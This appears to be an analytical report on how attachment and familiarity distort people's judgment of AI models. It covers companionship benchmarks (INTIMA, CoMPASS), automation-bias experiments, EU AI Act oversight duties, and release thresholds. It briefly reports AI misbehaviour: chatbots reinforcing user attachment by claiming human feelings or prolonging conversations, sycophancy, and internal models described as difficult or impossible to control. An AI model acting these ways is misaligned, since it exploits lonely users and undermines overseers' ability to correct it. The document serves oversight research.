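Arena's votes suggest that familiarity may matter. In March 2026, Arena began turning 10% of ordinary chats, in which users talk to a single model, into blind battles partway through. It found that models from the same company as the original model had an advantage. Voters may have recognized and preferred a familiar style. But a model may also be better at continuing a conversation that a similar model started, and users may have chosen that company because its models suit them. Arena now corrects for the advantage whatever its cause, so the correction,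 like style control, could be removing some real merit.

Researchers can measure how well the blinding works by asking raters to guess which model wrote an answer. They should use answers that the raters haven't already judged, because a rater who liked an answer may assume it came from her favorite model. If raters choosing between two models guess correctly 70% of the time, the comparison is far from blind.

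Rewriting all the answers in one common voice would keep raters from recognizing a model, but it would also remove whatever was good about the original voices. A better design uses both the original and rewritten answers, and recruits both regular users of a model and people who have never tried it. Newcomers may like the model's voice, but they can't recognize it. If the original voice raises the model's ratings by 4 points among newcomers and 10 among regular users, recognition may account for up to 6 points of the difference. Some of that difference could still reflect taste, because people who like a model's voice are more likely to become regular users.

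### Testing models for companionship behavior

Developers can also test, without human raters, whether a model encourages attachment. *INTIMA* (Kaffee, Pistilli and Jernite, 2025) provides 368 prompts based on 31 kinds of behavior, drawn mainly from Reddit posts about AI companions. In a typical prompt, the user tells the chatbot that it is the only one who truly understands them. Another language model then labels the reply as reinforcing companionship, maintaining boundaries or doing neither. For example, a reply reinforces companionship if it claims human feelings or tries to prolong the conversation, and maintains boundaries if it points the user toward other people or states that a program wrote it.

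All four models in the study reinforced companionship more often than they maintained boundaries. Gemma-3 did so the most and Phi-4 the least. Claude Sonnet 4 was the most likely to resist being treated as a person when users talked about love or friendship, but it set few boundaries when they disclosed problems such as anxiety or grief. OpenAI's o3-mini set more boundaries in those cases.

INTIMA scores a single reply, but attachment usually grows over many. *CoMPASS* (Singh, Keavney and colleagues, 2026) therefore tests conversations of up to 12 turns, in which a language model plays the user. It played four characters, including a recently widowed retiree who starts with small talk. In some conversations the character increasingly treated the chatbot as human, bonded with it, depended on it or did all three, and in others it did none of these. Eight models took part in 800 conversations,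 and two other models scored every reply on seven signals, from 0 (maintains a boundary) to 3 (actively reinforces the bond).

By the main judge's scores, six of the eight models reinforced the bond more when the user escalated in all three ways than when the user didn't escalate. The exceptions were Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Average scores across all conversations ranged from 0.14 for Claude Haiku to 0.99 for an older, fast version of Grok. Models from the same company tended to score alike regardless of size, which suggests that the score depends on how a company trains its models and that the company could change it.

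The second judge, GPT-5.2, ranked the eight models in almost the same order as the main judge, a Claude model that had also played the user, so favoritism toward other Claude models probably doesn't explain the ranking. But the judges differed on the size of the gaps between models. The highest score was 7.1 times the lowest in Claude's ratings and only 2.4 times in GPT-5.2's, and their scores led to different conclusions in 10 of 24 planned comparisons. Much of this came from how they used the scale, since Claude gave 52% of replies a zero and GPT-5.2 only 9%. Judges can agree on which model is worse but set very different thresholds, just as human raters can differ in their criterion but not in their sensitivity.

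Both tests measure what a model writes, not how attached its users become or how accurate they believe it is. A model could score badly on CoMPASS and still have users who know how often it is wrong. The scores would be more useful for choosing which models to use in the warm-and-wrong test. If attachment distorts judgment, regular users of high-scoring models should accept more wrong answers from their own assistant than from an unfamiliar one, and this difference should be smaller for regular users of low-scoring models.

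## Oversight by people who work with the model

A rater who overestimates a model adds a little to its score. If she also decides whether to approve its work, release it or switch it off, the same mistake can harm people who had no say in the decision. She has more reason to let the model proceed, because stopping it delays her colleagues immediately, while a bad output she let through may not be discovered for months, if ever. She also usually can't judge blind, because her job is to watch one particular model, which she may have used every day for a year.

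### Too much autonomy and missed danger

Suppose an insurer uses a model to assess claims. The supervisor believes it gets 98% of them right, so she lets it pay claims without anyone's signature. If it gets 93% right, it will make 700 mistakes in every 10,000 claims instead of the 200 she expected. In that case, she has given it too much autonomy because she overrated its ability.

A tester at an AI company can instead underestimate a model. She asks a new model to break into a test network, it fails, and she reports that it lacks the skill, but it would have succeeded with better tools or more attempts. Her calibration gap on this task is negative, and the company may release the model without knowing it has a dangerous ability.

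A supervisor who is fond of a model may find its errors easier to excuse, and a tester who thinks of language models as glorified autocomplete may not look very hard for advanced skills. But fondness could also lead a tester to miss a danger, because she thinks the model means well and sees no need to test it for harm. A manager who is contemptuous of the model might connect it to the payment system with no more thought than he would give a spreadsheet.

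Nobody has shown that emotional attachment distorts how people who work with a model judge its abilities. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) suggests that attachment could make people rely on models more for practical tasks as well as emotional ones, but leaves the question to future research. Almost all the evidence on oversight comes from people who were new to the system they were checking.

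### What Article 14 requires, and from whom

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act mentions automation bias by name. It covers "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess borrowers. The amended text, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, places the main duty on the provider, the company that develops the system. The provider must supply the system in a form that lets the people overseeing it understand its limits, interpret and override its output, stop it, and "remain aware of the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on its output.

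The European Commission's *Article 26* separately requires the deployer, the organization that uses the system, to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. Neither article sets a minimum share of errors that an overseer must catch.

The legal analysis *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that this focus on providers neglects design and context as causes of the bias. A provider can put a reminder on the screen, but the deployer decides how much time a caseworker has for each file. The analysis also discusses how hard the awareness duty will be to enforce. This difficulty seems likely, since an inspector can see a reminder but can't tell whether anyone has taken it in.

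These duties don't bind anyone yet, because amendments known as the Digital Omnibus on AI postponed them. The amendments took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 113* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include hiring and credit, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices. The original dates were 2 August 2026 and 2 August 2027, respectively. The amendments also weakened a general duty to train staff. Companies must now support the development of "AI literacy" but no longer have to ensure a sufficient level of it, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

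Article 14 doesn't mention attachment, and it doesn't govern an AI company's decision to release a model.

### Knowing about errors and following them anyway

Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, tested whether knowing that an AI can make mistakes changes how much people rely on it. Participants diagnosed a fictitious disease by judging whether a tissue image had more dark or light cells. An AI suggested an answer for each of 60 images and was wrong about ten, all of the same kind.

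In the first experiment, with 175 students, those who read that 20% of the AI's suggestions were wrong misjudged 13% of these ten images. Those who read that 80% were correct misjudged 20%, and those who read neither statement misjudged 29%. Only the difference between 13% and 29% was statistically reliable, and only in the second half of the images. A general warning also reduced errors in the second experiment. The third experiment, with 243 adults, repeated that warning and added a group that worked without AI.

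| Group | Errors where the AI was wrong | Errors on the same kind of image after the AI was switched off |
|---|---|---|
| AI, with warning | 32% | 15% |
| AI, no warning | 35% | 24% |
| No AI at any point | 4% | 6% |

The warning made no reliable difference while the AI was on. It may have helped afterwards, because only the unwarned group did reliably worse than people who had never had the AI. But the warned and unwarned groups did not reliably differ.

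Participants knew roughly how good the AI was. Most of those in the third experiment noticed that it made errors, and they estimated its error rate at 20% with the warning and 19% without, when the true rate was 17%. Although they slightly underrated the AI, they still gave the wrong answer on about a third of the images where it was misleading. In the first experiment, the group with no information made the most accurate estimate but also the most errors. So a nearly accurate estimate of the AI's error rate isn't enough for good oversight, because an overseer may know that one output in six is wrong and still not check the one in front of her.

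This was a 13-minute task about an imaginary disease, and professionals with real patients might take more care. But the physicians in Pakistan did much worse with flawed advice despite their training. That trial had no untrained group, so training may have prevented an even larger drop in performance. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* cites research in which clinicians reading chest X-rays followed wrong AI advice even though they knew the system was unreliable.

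### Green's objection to human oversight

In 2021 the researcher Ben Green published a critique of 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. He argued that people mostly can't do what these policies expect. Worse, the requirement can legitimize a faulty system, because an agency can assign an official to oversee it, call it safe and blame the official when it fails. Green wanted agencies to show, before using an algorithm, that it suits the task and that the planned oversight works. A practitioner quoted in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* complains that too many people treat human oversight as a "panacea".

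The third tissue experiment shows how oversight can look effective when it isn't. People working without the AI got only 3% of the images wrong, while people working with it got roughly 6% wrong. The AI alone got 17% wrong, so an agency could truthfully advertise that the people working with it corrected most of its errors.

Where a model is better than the people checking it, oversight can fail in a different way. Suppose the model is wrong in a share *e* of cases. The overseer catches and corrects a share *h* of its errors, but also replaces a share *f* of its right answers with wrong ones. She improves the results only if

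*e* × *h* > (1 − *e*) × *f*

If the model is wrong 20% of the time, an overseer who catches 60% of its errors and spoils 5% of its right answers corrects 12 cases in 100 and spoils 4. If a new model is wrong only 5% of the time, the same overseer corrects 3 and spoils almost 5, so she now makes the results worse even though her skill hasn't changed. Chanda's physicians would likewise have done better by always accepting the system's answer.

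The formula counts every error equally, which is often wrong. Catching one fatal dose can justify many needless delays. People may also want a human who can hear an appeal, regardless of how that affects the average.

Green has good reason to say that nobody should assume oversight works, but his argument doesn't show that it can't. A regulator could address much of his objection by requiring deployers to measure *h* and *f*. This would be new to inspectors, and *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) points out that traditional compliance tests can't easily handle a requirement like Article 14. Until someone measures how well oversight works, the power to intervene may reassure people more than it protects them. *The Social Intelligence Reliance Halo* cites a finding that people are more willing to use an imperfect algorithm when they have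 even slight control over it.

### Deciding before seeing the answer

Making a decision before seeing the AI's advice is one of the remedies for over-reliance with the clearest recent evidence. Yan (2026), in *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, randomly assigned 240 trainee teachers in China to three groups. The first group chose a teaching plan and a reason for it before seeing the AI's recommendation, and could then revise both. The second saw the recommendation first, and the third had no AI. Half of the recommendations were misleading.

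When the advice was misleading, people who had decided before seeing it got 53.5% of their final answers right, compared with 37.3% for those who saw the advice first. Those who decided first also copied the bad recommendation in full much less often (26% against 47%). When the advice was good, the two groups did about equally well, at 65.2% and 66.2% respectively.

That one-point difference could easily be chance, but the data are also compatible with a loss of around ten points. The size of the loss matters because most models are right well over half the time. If deciding first gains 16 points when the advice is bad and loses one when it is good, it helps overall as long as the model is right less than about 94% of the time. If it loses ten, it helps only when the model is right less than about 62% of the time. Deciding first also takes time, because the overseer has to do each case herself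 before she can check the model's answer, and this removes much of the reason for having the model.

*AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* found that letting people ask for AI advice only when they wanted it did not improve their overall performance. People who skipped the advice did better when it would have been wrong and worse when it would have been right. Those who asked for it were more likely to follow it, right or wrong, probably because they had asked when they were unsure.

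### Prompts that force reflection

A cognitive forcing function is a design that makes people think before accepting an answer. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), participants looked at meals and chose which ingredient to replace in order to cut carbohydrates. The table shows how often they picked the right ingredient.

| | No AI | AI with an explanation | AI with forced reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
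| All meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Meals where the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

Forcing people to reflect recovered less than half of what they lost when the AI was wrong. It didn't improve their results overall because they also relied less on correct answers, according to *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022). Participants found the designs that forced reflection more complex than plain explanations. People who enjoy hard thinking benefited more than those who don't, so a company that tests such a design mainly on staff who enjoy such thinking may expect too much from it.

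Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of 373 people in which three forcing designs did not reduce bias in decisions about psychiatric patients' risk of violence.

Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, had 214 people review an AI's plans and drafts for writing tasks, three of which contained planted errors. Questions about the plan's hidden assumptions led to less over-reliance than questions about what would happen if a step changed, but neither kind differed reliably from no questions in the main comparison. In a second analysis, which adjusted for differences between people and tasks, the assumption questions appear to make people less accurate. That analysis also reverses which tasks were hardest, so it may have scored right and wrong answers backwards, in which case the assumption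 questions made people considerably more accurate.

Participants preferred the what-if questions, which had worked less well. An organization that picks a safeguard by asking its overseers what they find helpful could choose a less effective one.

### Displays of uncertainty and planted errors

A model that marks its doubtful answers could help overseers decide what to check. In experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones when the wording matched the model's internal confidence. But this depends on the marked answers being more likely to be wrong, and on people noticing the marking. In *But it sounded confident*, people who read medical advice from a chatbot tended to find it confident even when the researchers had worded it tentatively. Disclaimers had inconsistent effects on whether they would seek a second opinion. If a model marks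 good answers as doubtful, overseers will spend time checking them and reject some.

Planting errors gives overseers practice and measures how many they catch. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* recommends, but does not test, training clinicians with deliberately wrong AI advice. Research on visual search offers indirect support. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues found in 2005 that people missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. Overseers of a very accurate model have the same problem, and planted errors make mistakes less rare. Airports already insert fake weapons into X-ray images of luggage for this reason.

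If an overseer catches 35 of 50 planted errors, her true detection rate is probably between about 57% and 83%, a rough estimate but far better than none. The planted errors need to resemble the model's own, and the organization has to remove every one before anyone acts on it. Planted errors can also make overseers trust the model too little. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 57 studies, found cases in which clinicians' trust collapsed after they saw a system make mistakes, even though it was performing as well as expected. The organization should therefore tell overseers afterwards which errors it planted.

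### A second reviewer who doesn't know the model

When a system identifies someone remotely from biometric data, such as a face on camera, Article 14 already requires two competent people to confirm the match separately before the deployer acts on it. National or EU law can waive this requirement for police, border, migration and asylum authorities.

If two reviewers each miss 30% of errors independently, only 9% of errors will get past both. But reviewers who see the same persuasive answer tend to miss the same errors. If their misses have a correlation of 0.5, about 20% will get past both. A second reviewer also doubles the staff time for every case. And if each reviewer wrongly rejects 10% of good outputs and either can block one, up to 19% of good outputs will be rejected.

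A reviewer with no history with the model can't share the regular overseer's attachment to it, so the two should share fewer errors if attachment causes some of them. Adding such a reviewer is a sensible precaution, but no direct evidence supports it. A newcomer can still be misled by fluent writing, and she doesn't know the model's usual mistakes. She may be most useful if she judges the output before hearing what the regular overseer thinks.

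### Release thresholds set in advance

Before testing a model, a company can also decide which results would prevent or limit its release. This makes it harder to lower the standard for a model that its staff have come to like. OpenAI had no such threshold for sycophancy when it released its April 2025 update.

Thresholds for dangerous abilities have since affected a release. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that OpenAI slowed the release of its Astra model in August 2026 because it couldn't rule out critical cybersecurity abilities. In September, OpenAI said that Astra had reached the "critical" threshold and that only trusted testers would get its strongest cybersecurity abilities at first, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). Delay was expensive because OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the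 public.

Taking precautions when a danger can't be ruled out protects well against underrating a model, because a failed test no longer counts as proof that the model lacks the ability. But people still have to decide how hard to test and which safeguards are enough. Anthropic, for example, said in August that its most capable models would not need a pause if the company followed the safeguards in its 186-page report.

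### What laboratory staff think of their own models

AI companies have published a lot about users' attachment to chatbots, but apparently no measurements of their own staff's attachment. Such measurements would be useful because staff who test the models may also depend on them. Anthropic's staff used Mythos 5 and an unreleased "Model 2" heavily for programming, agentic work and generating data, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). People who rely on a model this way have a practical reason to want it approved, even if they aren't attached to it. Before each release, a company could ask evaluators how attached they are to the model and how much they rely on it, then compare their verdicts with those of outsiders.

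Known staff opinion doesn't suggest blind affection for the models. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), published by Axios in November, reported that many employees of the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. It draws on accounts from more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates, who said the models had been difficult or impossible to control in internal tests. Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

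These employees think the models are extremely able, and that is part of what frightens them. Working closely with a model can evidently raise a person's opinion of its ability while lowering their confidence that it is safe to use, so a single question about "trust" would not capture both beliefs.

The report can't show how common this view is, because worried people have more reason to talk to a journalist. It also doesn't state whether the employees were attached to the models, and their fear doesn't rule that out. But it counts against the idea that working closely with a model inevitably makes people complacent.

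Several employees told Mills that executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were. Levie also complained about distance from the work, but here executives supposedly underrate a danger. This is the employees' account, and some leaders have expressed worry openly. Anthropic's head of alignment, who works on making models behave as intended, wrote in September that development was becoming "too fast for us to keep safe". OpenAI told Mills that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases.

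Some insiders want to keep the strongest models inside the companies. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". Keeping models internal would also make independent oversight harder, because only the people who built a model or used it in their work would have experience with it. A reviewer with no history with the model would have to come from outside the company, and the company would have to give her access.
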